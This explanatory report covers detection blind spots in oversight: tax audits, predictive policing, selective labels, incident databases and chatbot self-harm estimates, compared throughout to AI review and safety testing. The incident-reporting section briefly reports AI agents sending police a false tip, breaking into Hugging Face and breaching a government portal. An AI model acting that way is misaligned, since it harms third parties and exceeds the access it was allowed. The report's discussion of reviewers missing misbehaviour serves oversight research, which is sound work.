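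Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction for the patrol findings. If the officer goes to A on 90% of days and to B on 10%, the police should discard 90% of the findings from A and 10% of those from B before updating the forecast. They then keep one tenth of A's findings and nine tenths of B's, which offsets the ninefold difference in visits. Survey statisticians do much the same when they weight each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the simulations, the corrected urn moved towards the true crime rates.

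The correction works only if the overseer knows how likely officers were to visit each place, and if that likelihood is never zero. It also assumes that officers who visit a place find crime in proportion to how much there is. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real crime data are skewed by area and type of crime, which might make their solution fail. In AI oversight terms, the correction adjusts for uneven coverage but not for uneven detection rates.

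An AI developer could create a similar loop by basing each year's safety tests on the previous year's failures. The tests would keep finding familiar kinds of problems, and the growing record of them would seem to justify more of the same tests.

### Selective labels

A loop is hard for the people in it to notice because they have no results for the cases they didn't examine. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this for bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Anyone testing whether a computer model would make better bail decisions therefore has results only for the defendants whom judges considered safe enough to release.

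The same difficulty affects AI systems that help with decisions in other fields. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that evaluators have to use data collected under the decision system they hope to improve.

One partial solution, which Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction, relies on differences between judges. Say a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80, and both see a similar mix of people. The evaluator takes the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and has the model detain the ten it rates as riskiest. That leaves 80 people released, the same number as under the strict judge, so the evaluator can compare how many in each group failed to return to court. But this method can't show what the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge detained would have done if released.

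Reweighting the known cases often fails too. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that the usual corrections for biased samples may not work here even when researchers can see everything the decision-maker saw. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, an evaluator has no released defendants of that kind to give extra weight. The paper proposes using experts' agreement to help fill in the missing outcomes. That seems reasonable when experts agree because they are right, but it would build in any mistake they all share.

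With AI, outcomes may be missing for whole areas of use. Audits of whether language models treat social groups differently have concentrated on settings such as hiring and criminal justice. Regulation has a similar focus, as in New York City's law on automated hiring tools and the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses. Auditors who look only at these settings can't find out how the same models behave in other uses, such as ordering someone's lunch.

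### An audit that started from everyday life

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes its settings from the American Time Use Survey, a government study of how people spend their days. The survey sorts activities into 17 broad categories, from childcare to shopping, and was not designed with AI bias in mind. The researchers paired each of 268 specific activities with race, gender identity and political ideology, which gave 804 combinations to test.

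For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote a short scenario with two reasonable choices, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The scenario could not mention or hint at the characteristic under test. The model then played 20 characters from each social group, and the researchers compared how often each group's characters chose each option. They kept a scenario if the difference between groups was statistically significant. If it was not, they could try the combination up to three more times with a new scenario. Two researchers also screened the scenarios for hints and incoherence.

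This produced 506 cases of bias across all 17 categories and 215 activities. For example, only 25% of the "very conservative" characters completed the census online, while every character in the other ideological groups did. All the non-binary characters made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one. In 48.6% of the cases, all 20 characters in at least one group made the same choice, despite their different backgrounds and personalities.

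Alexander and colleagues state that they were searching for differences and that their results do not show how common such differences are, so 506 out of 804, or 63%, should not be taken as the share of everyday situations that produce bias. Repeated attempts also make false alarms more likely. With four independent tries at the usual 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce at least one "significant" result almost 19% of the time, although a preliminary check that discarded small differences would have lowered this somewhat.

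Most of the cases are probably not flukes, however. The researchers reran 306 of them on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, and the groups' choices fell in the same relative order in 92.8% and 94.1% of cases. Both models received the same scenarios and characters, so this doesn't rule out a bias that GPT-5.4 introduced when it wrote the scenarios. The characters also had explicit social identities, whereas a real personal agent might have to infer its user's. The survey lists what Americans do, which may differ from what they ask agents to do. The audit suggests that u in the formula is above zero in these neglected settings, but it doesn't estimate u or show whether it is higher or lower than the rate in hiring.

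The researchers then showed 500 US adults pairs from the same 306 cases and asked which deserved review more urgently, collecting 8,010 choices. Participants gave high priority to cases from 16 of the 17 categories, and a case's category explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority. A list of sensitive fields would therefore be a poor guide to the cases that worried them. Different participants chose the same case in 52.9% of repeated comparisons, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

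Participants' written explanations show a problem with letting the public choose what to audit. Some participants dismissed a difference because it matched a stereotype they believed. In a scenario with a stranger at the door, female characters set off an outdoor siren more often than male ones. One participant objected that the AI was portraying women as fearful, but another thought the behaviour was realistic. Alexander and colleagues conclude that crowd rankings should guide further investigation but should not be the only basis for deciding what counts as harmful. Auditors who examined only the cases that most people found suspicious would tend to miss widely shared biases.

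## What do tax audits show about the evasion they miss?

Few other fields have evidence as good as tax enforcement's about what their inspectors miss. Tax authorities choose some people to audit at random, which keeps both the inspectors' and the public's suspicions out of the choice. They aim the rest of their audits at people they suspect, so researchers can compare the two groups. In the United States, a crackdown on foreign bank accounts provided a third source of evidence by exposing people who had probably been hiding income when examiners audited them earlier.

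### A random sample of taxpayers

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs random audits through its National Research Program. The sample is stratified, meaning the IRS divides taxpayers into groups and draws at random from each. It samples a larger share of some groups, such as people with high incomes, and researchers then weight the results to correct for this.

*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2023) analysed 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. Examiners had checked each person's whole return against the taxpayer's records and reports from outsiders such as employers. The paper counts all under-reporting as evasion, including honest mistakes, and measures it as a share of true income, which is the income people reported plus the unreported income examiners found.

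Overall, examiners found that 4.0% of true income went unreported. The share was about 4% to 5% through most of the income distribution but fell steeply within the top 0.1%, reaching 0.6% in the top 0.01%, or one taxpayer in 10,000. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the people with the highest incomes underreported the smallest share of their income.

Guyton and colleagues ranked people by their income after the examiners' corrections and still found the drop. This counts against the explanation that people who hide most of a large income no longer look rich, leaving only honest people in the top group.

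### Income that somebody else reports

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in Denmark with more than 40,000 taxpayers, half of whom the tax authorities chose at random and audited thoroughly. Evasion was close to zero on income that third parties such as employers and banks also reported, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Audits and letters threatening an audit led people to declare more self-reported income the next year. They had no effect on third-party-reported income, where there was little evasion to deter.

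US estimates follow the same pattern. In the IRS figures that Guyton and colleagues cite, the under-reporting rate is 1% for wages, which employers report and withhold tax from. It rises to 7% for income with substantial outside reporting, 19% for income with some, and 63% for income with little or none.

About 90% of the income of the bottom 99% comes from wages and pensions. In the top 0.01%, about two thirds comes from private businesses, capital gains and other sources about which the IRS gets much less information from third parties. Under-reporting should therefore be higher at the top, but examiners found less of it there. This suggests that audits miss evasion by the richest taxpayers, but the evidence is only circumstantial, since rich people might be more careful for other reasons, such as a higher chance of an audit.

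### Targeted audits found more than the random sample implied

The IRS's targeted audits allow a more direct check. Between 2007 and 2013, they covered an average of 17% of the top 0.01% each year, and examiners recommended $967 million a year in extra tax for this group. Even if everyone not audited had paid in full, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed. The estimate from the random audits, which should represent the whole group, was below 0.05%.

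Evasion among some members of a group cannot exceed evasion in the whole group, so one of the figures must be wrong. Chance could explain the difference, because an estimate for so few people is imprecise, and Guyton and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may not be statistically significant on its own. But it is hard to believe that the targeted audits caught every dollar. If they caught half, which still seems generous, the random audits should have produced a figure of about 2.4%, and the sample is large enough to rule out that figure.

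According to a newer version of the paper, *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025), the $967 million is what examiners recommended before any appeals, so taxpayers may not have owed all of it. But appeals would have to overturn more than 95% of it to bring it down to the random-audit figure. A likelier explanation for the gap is that the random audits used standard procedures for individual returns, while the targeted audits included specialised programmes for very wealthy people.

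### Offshore accounts

In 2008, the US government began pursuing foreign banks that held Americans' hidden money. It then let taxpayers disclose their accounts and pay penalties without facing criminal prosecution. This gave Guyton and colleagues two lists of likely evaders: 50,020 people who joined the disclosure programmes, and 31,752 who first declared an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011.

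Some of these people had been randomly audited before they came forward. Examiners had checked whether 98 people on the first list and 41 on the second were declaring their foreign accounts properly, and had flagged fewer than five on each list. The detection rate was therefore at most about 4% for the first list and 10% for the second.

These numbers are small, and they probably understate the detection rate, because anyone caught by a random audit had no secret left to disclose and so would not appear on the lists. Guyton and colleagues therefore also looked at the full random sample, where examiners very rarely found undeclared foreign accounts at any income level. Yet nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appeared on one of the two lists, which include only some of the evaders.

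Before the 2009 tax year, examiners in the random audit programme missed undeclared foreign accounts mostly because they did not specifically check for them. In later years they did check, but they still missed nearly all of the accounts because they had no independent record of what foreign banks held. Foreign banks began sending the IRS such records only in 2014.

Hidden wealth was also more concentrated than other wealth. The top 0.01% by income owned 21% of the $124 billion that people on the second list disclosed, compared with about 7% of wealth that was not hidden. People who come forward may differ from those who stay hidden, but leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank suggest the concentration may be even greater. In those records, the wealthiest 0.01% of Scandinavians owned about half of the Scandinavian money.

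### Business income

The random audits also missed evasion inside "pass-through" businesses, which are partnerships and S corporations. These businesses pay no corporate income tax. They tell each owner how much of the profit to report on a personal tax return. If the business understates its profit, an owner's return can match the paperwork exactly and still be wrong.

Examiners can discover this only by auditing the business's own return. In the random audits, they did so for fewer than 5% of owners. They found 4.6% of pass-through business income missing, compared with 36.7% for people who ran a business in their own name, whose accounts they checked directly.

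A small programme of random audits of S corporations for 2003 and 2004 provides better evidence. Across 4,515 returns, examiners found that businesses had left out 19.5% of their true net income. But even in these audits, under-reporting seemed to fall among the highest-income owners. Among large S corporations, it was about 15% for most groups of owners but only about 5% for owners in the top 0.1% by income.

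Either these firms were unusually honest or they were too complicated for the standard audit. To find out which, Guyton and colleagues looked at "microcaptive" insurance, in which business owners pay premiums to an offshore insurer they also own and deduct the payments from their taxable profits. The IRS required participants to identify themselves, and 12,874 S corporation owners did. Participation rose sharply with income, and at the top nearly all participants owned large S corporations, the group that had seemed honest in the audits.

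Such insurance can be legal, but the 2025 version cites an internal IRS review that judged most of the disclosed arrangements abusive. Given this and the offshore evidence, weak detection explains at least part of the drop much better than exceptional honesty does.

Counting by taxpayer, the audits failed in detection, because examiners audited the owner and missed the problem. But they failed in coverage if we count dollars of income, much of which examiners never checked. About 45% of the highest earners' reported income came through businesses whose returns examiners rarely opened. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by choosing AI agents at random and then testing only the model inside each one.

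### Why random choice was not enough

Random choice removes selection bias, but it does nothing to help examiners find what is wrong. Even in a perfect sample, what they record is

recorded rate = detection rate × true rate

Suppose most taxpayers hide 5% of their income and examiners find 80% of what they hide. Their recorded evasion rate is then 4%. If the richest taxpayers hide 10% of their income but examiners find only a twentieth of that, their recorded rate is 0.5%. This is an eighth of the rate for other taxpayers, even though the richest hide twice as large a share of their income.

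The comparison between groups failed because the evasion hardest to detect was concentrated in one small group. If examiners had missed the same share of evasion in every group, the recorded rates would all have been too low, but the comparison would still have been right.

Guyton and colleagues stress that these limits come from the audit procedures of 2006 to 2013 and may not apply to random audits in general. They still consider random audits the best way to measure simple kinds of evasion. Likewise, an AI developer that reads a random sample of chat logs will undercount any misuse its reviewers can't recognise. It will also misjudge who is responsible for it if some users disguise their requests better than others.

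### How much did the audits miss?

No data set combines a random sample with thorough detection, so any corrected figure depends on assumptions. For offshore income in 2007, Guyton and colleagues started with an outside estimate that US households held $1,058 billion in tax havens. They assumed that 95% of this wealth was hidden and earned a taxable return of 6% a year, which gives about $60 billion of unreported income. For pass-through businesses, they assumed that 20% of business income went unreported and belonged to the same income groups as the reported income.

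They added these amounts to an estimate that already included the IRS's correction for differences in examiners' skill. The new estimate was that people in the bottom 90% failed to report about 10% of their true income, and the top 1% about 16%. The added amounts multiplied total unreported income by only 1.19, but multiplied the top 1%'s by 1.5.

The 2025 version gives three scenarios. The figures below leave out the correction for examiners' skill, so they are lower than the 16% above.

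| | Random audits alone | Low scenario | Middle scenario | High scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 1%'s true income that goes unreported | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Top 1%'s share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |

In the low scenario, the top 1% hides about the same share of its income as everyone else, and in the other two it hides a larger share. The evidence that random audits badly understated evasion at the top therefore seems strong, but the evidence that the rich evade more than other people is weaker.

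Later data give the middle scenario some support. Johannesen and colleagues (2024) used foreign banks' reports to the IRS to estimate that the top 0.01% owned about 33% of the money that individuals and partnerships held in tax havens. The assumed share is 36% in the middle scenario and 23% in the low one. However, the data cover 2015 to 2018, after enforcement had changed what people held offshore.

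### Why people who can afford concealment buy it

Guyton and colleagues explain the concentration at the top by extending a standard economic model of tax evasion from 1972. In that model, taxpayers choose how much income to hide, weighing the tax they would save against the risk of a penalty. The extension lets them pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely, for example by setting up an offshore company. A taxpayer chooses whatever gives the highest value of

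(1 − p) · u((1 − τ)y + τe − κ) + p · u((1 − τ)y − θτe − κ)

Here y is true income, e is the hidden part, τ is the tax rate and θ is the penalty as a fraction of the evaded tax. κ is the cost of concealment, which is zero for anyone who doesn't buy it. The function u converts money into satisfaction, and each extra dollar adds less than the one before.

The chance of being caught, p, is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the examiner finds the evasion. Concealment lowers the second chance, which earlier models implicitly set at 100%.

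Suppose concealment costs $50,000 and cuts the chance of being caught from 20% to 2%. Two people each hide a tenth of their income, the tax rate is 35%, and the penalty is 20% of the evaded tax. Ignoring their dislike of risk:

- Someone with an income of $200,000 evades $7,000 and would pay $8,400 if caught. Cutting the risk by 18 percentage points is worth about $1,500, so concealment is a waste of money.
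- Someone with an income of $20 million evades $700,000 and would pay $840,000 if caught. The same cut in risk is worth about $151,000, three times what it costs.

The general result is that concealment pays above some level of income, unless the share of income people want to hide shrinks toward zero as they get richer. A harsh enough penalty for concealment could also keep it from paying. The model doesn't imply that only the rich conceal, because cheap methods such as taking payment in cash are open to people at every income.

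A second result is that concealment becomes more attractive when ordinary audits catch more ordinary evasion. In the same example, concealment is worth about $38,000 to someone with an income of $5 million if the chance of being caught without it is 20%. That is less than it costs, so the person doesn't buy it. If the IRS doubles that chance to 40%, concealment is worth about $80,000 and the person buys it. Recorded evasion could then fall after the extra audits partly because more of the evasion was hidden.

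The model fits the pattern in the data, but Guyton and colleagues did not test it by changing the audit rate and watching who bought concealment. In the model, a fixed cost of concealment produces the pattern even when everyone has the same preferences, so the pattern doesn't require rich people to be less honest than others.

### Estimating what examiners miss

The IRS corrects its official estimates with detection-controlled estimation, a method that the economist Jonathan Feinstein applied to safety violations at US nuclear power plants in 1989 and to income tax in 1991. It infers how much evasion examiners miss from differences between the examiners. An example adapted from Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*, shows the steps:

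1. The tax authority assigns 1,000 returns to examiners without regard to how much each taxpayer might be hiding. Each examiner should then get a similar mix.
2. Thorough examiners receive 100 of the returns and find an average of $1,000 of hidden income in each. Typical examiners receive the other 900 and find an average of $200.
3. Because the returns are alike apart from chance, the gap must come from the examiners. The statistician assumes that the thorough ones found everything, so the true average is $1,000 for all the returns.
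4. Total hidden income is therefore $1 million. The examiners found $280,000 of it between them, so the statistician multiplies what they found by about 3.6.

In practice, the method also uses a statistical model to adjust for differences between the returns. Reck and colleagues report that the most thorough IRS examiners find about three times as much under-reporting as the average examiner. For 2008 to 2013, the method raised estimated under-reporting from 3.8% of true income to 10.7%, so nearly two thirds of the estimated total was evasion that no examiner had found.

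The third step is the weak point. Suppose every taxpayer in the example also has $500 in a foreign account that no examiner can detect. The true average is now $1,500, but thorough examiners still find $1,000 and typical ones $200, so the method gives the same answer. It can estimate what the best examiners would have found in every case, but it misses evasion that none of them can detect. Guyton and colleagues argue that this happened with offshore accounts and most pass-through businesses.

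The method can also overcorrect. If managers give the most suspicious returns to their best examiners, those examiners will find more evasion partly because those returns contain more of it. Some examiners who seem thorough may be demanding tax that people don't owe.

An AI company could use the same method by randomly assigning transcripts to reviewers who differ in skill. It would learn how much misbehaviour its weaker reviewers miss, but nothing about misbehaviour that none of them can recognise.

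### The dispute with Auten and Splinter

In May 2021, the economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter published a comment on the first version of the Guyton paper, arguing that its estimates of evasion at the top had an "inherent upward bias". They objected to how the paper estimated the offshore and pass-through evasion that random audits missed. According to Reck and colleagues, Auten and Splinter did not dispute that the audits missed a lot of it.

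Auten and Splinter's main objection was that the first version had multiplied everyone's detected evasion by the same factor within broad categories. In the example above, a taxpayer who hid $1,000 and met a thorough examiner would end up with an estimate of about $3,600, which is far too high. People with a lot of detected evasion are more likely to have had thorough examiners, so Auten and Splinter argued for giving them smaller multipliers.

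Reck and colleagues agreed about those taxpayers but pointed out that estimates for others are too low. In the example, nine taxpayers in ten hid $1,000 and met a typical examiner, and each gets an estimate of about $710. The two kinds of error cancel in the total, but each moves people up or down the income ranking, so the net effect on the top 1% could be upward or downward.

They then tried multipliers that shrink as detected evasion grows. These lowered the estimate for the top 1% when applied to each person's total income, as Auten and Splinter had predicted, but left it about the same or raised it when applied separately to each type of income. Reck and colleagues prefer the second approach because it is closer to how the IRS makes its own adjustments, though they say no available method is definitive.

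Auten and Splinter also thought that unreported pass-through income was better estimated at 15% than at 20%. The S corporation study had given 12% to 16%. Reck and colleagues replied that the study had divided missing income by a total that counted losses as positive amounts, which made the total too large for this purpose. Using net income instead, they got about 19%. This seems a good estimate for S corporations, but there is much less evidence about partnerships.

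The criticism about multipliers exposed an uncertainty but didn't establish an upward bias. The 2023 version no longer used a uniform multiplier for its main estimate. It also showed that the estimate for the top 1% could move from about 12% of true income to about 22%, depending on how researchers chose to distribute the evasion that examiners missed.

These choices also affect estimates of inequality. In Auten and Splinter's work, adding unreported income lowers the top 1%'s share of all income by an average of 0.8 percentage points for 2006 to 2013. In the 2023 Guyton paper, it raises the share by about 1.1 points. In *Income Inequality in the United States*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) trace three quarters of the gap between their estimates for 2019 and Auten and Splinter's to eight differences in method. Zucman is also an author of the Guyton paper, so the sides in the inequality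 debate overlap with those in the evasion debate.

### The official tax gap and partnerships

The IRS defines the gross tax gap as the tax that people and companies owe but don't pay voluntarily and on time. In October 2024, it projected a gap of $696 billion for the 2022 tax year. It has cautioned that its estimates cannot fully represent offshore activity or income from pass-through businesses, because it lacks the data. Guyton and colleagues estimated that evasion through these two channels added about $39 billion a year to the gap in federal individual income tax from 2008 to 2013.

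Offshore evasion has probably fallen since then, but pass-through evasion may have grown. Pass-through income rose from 11% of the top 1%'s income in the 1980s to 36% in recent years. The audit rate for partnerships and S corporations fell by more than 80% between 2011 and 2019, to about 0.05%. People who reported incomes of $25,000 or less were about seven times as likely to be audited as these businesses.

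More recent evidence suggests that examiners find a lot of unpaid tax when they audit complicated partnerships. The 2025 version cites an estimate by Hess and colleagues (2024) that audits of partnerships owned by other partnerships bring in $20 for every dollar the IRS spends on them, compared with $10 for simple partnerships. But those audits were targeted, so they don't measure how common evasion is among the partnerships the IRS didn't audit. The IRS last ran a random audit programme for partnerships in 1982.

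## What do incident reports leave out, and does a low count mean safety?

Nobody searches for most AI incidents the way tax examiners search for evasion. An incident is reported only if someone notices a harm, connects it with AI and tells somebody else. Many harms go unreported, and whether a harm is reported depends on what kind it is and who suffers it.

### From a harm to a database entry

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages a harm must pass to appear in a public incident database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. One of their examples is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone naming the pattern. Any of the six stages could keep a harm like this out of the database.

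A harm can't be reported until somebody detects it. Slow harms that affect many people a little tend to go undetected, because a rejected applicant, for example, sees only one refusal and not the pattern across postcodes. Actions that leave a trace nobody reads also tend to go undetected. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), an Anthropic model under test sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July 2026, but Anthropic didn't detect this until late September.

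Somebody must then attribute the harm to AI, but the applicant may blame a loan officer. Even expert victims can have trouble identifying AI as the cause. Hugging Face detected a break-in by OpenAI's agents and shut it down on its own, KQED reports, but days passed before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

At the third stage, a record has to survive. If the lender keeps the scores but not the inputs, nobody can reconstruct the pattern later. Under zero data retention, any evidence has to come from the customer.

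At the disclosure stage, the record has to reach someone willing to report it. The lender has obvious reasons not to. Governments may also withhold terrorism-related incidents for national security reasons. Some disclosures arrive late or in odd places. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that one of its agents had breached a government statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox.

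Which incidents a database records depends on how it finds them. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, and 123 named people made 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most of them come across an article and send it in. The OECD's Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news stories. Neither database is likely to record a harm that no news outlet covered.

Last, the harm has to fit the database's scope. *The Agent Incident Registry*, for instance, leaves out older kinds of AI that decide who is eligible for something, so it would exclude the credit-scoring model even if a newspaper had exposed it.

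The losses at these stages compound, and they vary greatly between harms. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to include a high share of sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people who complain loudly, such as a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States.

Databases can also overcount. The OECD monitor treats articles about one event as separate incidents if they appear more than four days apart, and it includes general stories about a trend. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, it listed 9,218 incidents and the AI Incident Database listed 1,460. Much of that difference may come from the databases' different methods.

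### Three quantities in one number

The number of reports a database receives about a product is

reports = exposure × harms per use × share of harms reported

If there were 10 reports last year and 20 this year, the counts alone can't show why. People may have used the product twice as much, or it may have become twice as dangerous. Use and danger may both have stayed the same while a famous lawsuit made journalists twice as likely to report an incident. The product could even have become half as dangerous while its use quadrupled.

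A count of zero is just as ambiguous. It could mean that a product is safe, that hardly anyone uses it, or that nobody reports what goes wrong.

To separate the three, an analyst needs a measure of exposure and a way to find harms that doesn't depend on reports. Analysts rarely have either for AI, though some older fields have both, at least for a sample.

### Hospitals, medicines and aircraft

Hospitals keep medical records whether or not anyone files an incident report, so investigators can compare the two. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services did this in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Reviewers examined the records of a random sample of 780 patients discharged in October 2008 who were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and identified events in which medical care had harmed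 them. The inspector general then asked the hospitals which of these events were in their incident reporting systems, and about 14% were.

Staff had not regarded most of the missing events, about 61% of all harm events, as something to report. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Telling staff to be more diligent would help only with this second group. The remaining 14% were reported, but the true share is probably lower, because reviewers couldn't find harm that nobody had written down.

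The inspector general's later study, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), found that hospitals captured about half of the harm events among patients from October 2018. Better reporting may explain the rise from the earlier study, but so may a broader idea of what counts as capturing an event. Either way, a hospital whose reports tripled between the two studies might have had no more harm than before.

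Doctors report an even smaller share of patients' bad reactions to medicines. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the number of reactions reported to the authorities with a fuller count. In the median study, 94% of reactions went unreported.

NASA runs a voluntary reporting system for US aviation. The *Registry* cites NASA's warning that the reports can't show how many events happen in total or give a stable trend. Pilots' reports can still explain how a near-collision came about, which is useful even to someone who doesn't know how many there were.

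Harm from AI may be harder to detect than harm in hospitals was in 2008. Hospitals have professional staff, reporting forms and a medical record for every patient. Most people who receive bad advice from a chatbot have none of these, although the provider may still have the conversation.

### Can a low count be a bad sign?

Two studies suggest that organisations can differ greatly in the share of their harms they report, which would make report counts a poor basis for comparing their safety. If every organisation reported the same share, the one with the fewest reports per unit of exposure would still be the safest.

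Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, found that major US airlines with more minor incidents per flight in the 1990s did not have a higher risk of passenger death. The correlations were, if anything, slightly negative, whereas they should have been positive if minor incidents were a good warning of disasters.

*Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (Saloniemi and Oksanen, 1998) found a much stronger negative relationship in Finnish construction. Between 1977 and 1991, the rates of recorded accidents and deaths had a correlation of about −0.8, so deaths tended to be more common when fewer accidents were recorded.

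One explanation is that a death is hard to hide, whereas a sprained wrist enters the statistics only if somebody reports it. If workers fear blame, or their employer rewards teams for accident-free months, minor accidents go unreported. The hazards remain, and an organisation that doesn't know about small problems can't fix them before they become big ones.

But other explanations don't involve reporting. Minor and fatal accidents can have different causes. Gloves, for example, can prevent many cut hands on a building site but won't prevent falls from scaffolding. Chance is a serious possibility for the airlines, because fatal crashes are so rare that a single one can change an airline's position. The Finnish result covers only fifteen years, and anything that changed gradually over that time, such as the mix of building work or the rules on compensation for small injuries, could have pushed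 the two rates in opposite directions.

The two studies are good evidence against the very common practice of treating a low count of minor events as proof of safety. Neither shows that a lack of reports makes an organisation dangerous. They also don't support treating a high count as proof of safety, since an airline with many incidents may simply be badly run.

The same confusion could easily arise with AI developers. Suppose one developer has 20 serious incidents in a year, finds half of them and publishes what it finds. Another has 60 and publishes 5% of them. The public sees ten incidents at the first company and three at the second, although the second had three times as many. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that offer information will also face more scrutiny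 than those that don't.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate exposure from danger where the public databases hold very little data. Their test case is how often chatbots respond badly to US users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six concerned individual people, three described safety tests in which chatbots had given harmful answers, and three described broader patterns. A language model estimated how many harms each entry represented. Its total rose from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, almost entirely because of two entries. One of them multiplied the estimate by thousands because OpenAI had chosen to publish a figure for how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

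The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, with four harms between them.

To estimate the number of conversations, the researchers combined several other sources:

1. They took the number of people who used ChatGPT each week, assumed that 18% were in the United States, and scaled the result up to cover other chatbots according to each platform's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
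2. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to every month and every chatbot gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. This is the exposure.
3. OpenAI had also published test results for successive models. From these the researchers estimated that ChatGPT responded badly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Multiplying month by month gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

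| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms in the OECD monitor, after cleaning | 1 | 4 | 4 times |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Estimated harmful share | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

On these estimates, total harm grew, but each relevant conversation became much less likely to go wrong. Someone who looked only at the databases would instead conclude that chatbots had become several times more dangerous.

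The gap between a dozen entries and 4 million conversations doesn't measure under-reporting, though. Most of the individual entries are about people who died or injured themselves, while the estimate counts every conversation in which the chatbot responded badly, whether or not the user came to harm.

The estimated fall in the rate comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models, because the estimate holds the rate at 60% until the end of July 2025. On this estimate, about four fifths of that year's harmful conversations occur in the first seven months. The improvement would be smaller if the new models behaved worse with real users than in the tests, for instance because their answers deteriorated over long conversations. OpenAI says its later models hold up better in long conversations.

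The 60% figure is probably too high, because OpenAI tested conversations that it called challenging, and a model that fails most of the hard cases may handle ordinary ones well. This selection bias matters less for the trend if performance on hard and ordinary conversations improved by a similar proportion.

The estimate also depends heavily on the 0.15% figure. OpenAI published it once, late in the period, but the estimate applies it to both years. If people became more willing to confide in chatbots, there were fewer relevant conversations in 2024 than the estimate implies. The estimate also assumes one relevant conversation per user per week, so it misses additional conversations by the same person, while a conversation that ran for more than a week could be counted more than once.

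ChatGPT's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the assumption that other chatbots behaved in the same way became more important. Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini. Apps that let users talk to fictional characters have fewer users, but they are popular with teenagers, and most of the best-known deaths involve teenagers.

A rough check suggests that the overall rate could have fallen even if there is quite a large error here. If ChatGPT had 60% of the relevant conversations in 2025, and the other services still responded badly in 60% of theirs, the overall rate would be about 44%, well below 60%. There would be about 5.3 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million. However, if rival services started with a much lower rate than ChatGPT and then got worse, the overall rate might not have fallen.

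Mengesha and colleagues call their confidence medium. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, exposure rose and the rate fell in 59% of their simulations. Both rose in 10%, and the remaining 32% were inconclusive. Medium confidence seems about right for evidence of this kind. A falling rate is the best guess, but the figure of 4 million is too uncertain to rely on.

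The researchers could not use the same approach to classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported, so there is no exposure figure to compare with the reports.

### What a registry of agent failures can tell us

*The Agent Incident Registry* draws on 17 kinds of source, in which its curators found 602 candidate reports before merging duplicates. They state that the registry can't supply a failure rate, or show how risky a particular company's products are or how well a safeguard works. Companies with established programmes for disclosing flaws appear more often, and people seldom report a safeguard that held.

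Its results show how the counts could mislead. Among records in which an agent built on generative AI took the action, 24% involved actual harm to someone. That percentage depends on how much security researchers publish, so it isn't the chance that an agent's failure does harm. Across the whole registry, only five of the 285 records from security disclosures and research demonstrations involved actual harm, compared with 179 of the 202 from attacks and accidents in real use. When the curators removed records from the ten websites that had supplied the most, the share of agent records involving actual harm rose from 24% to 40%.

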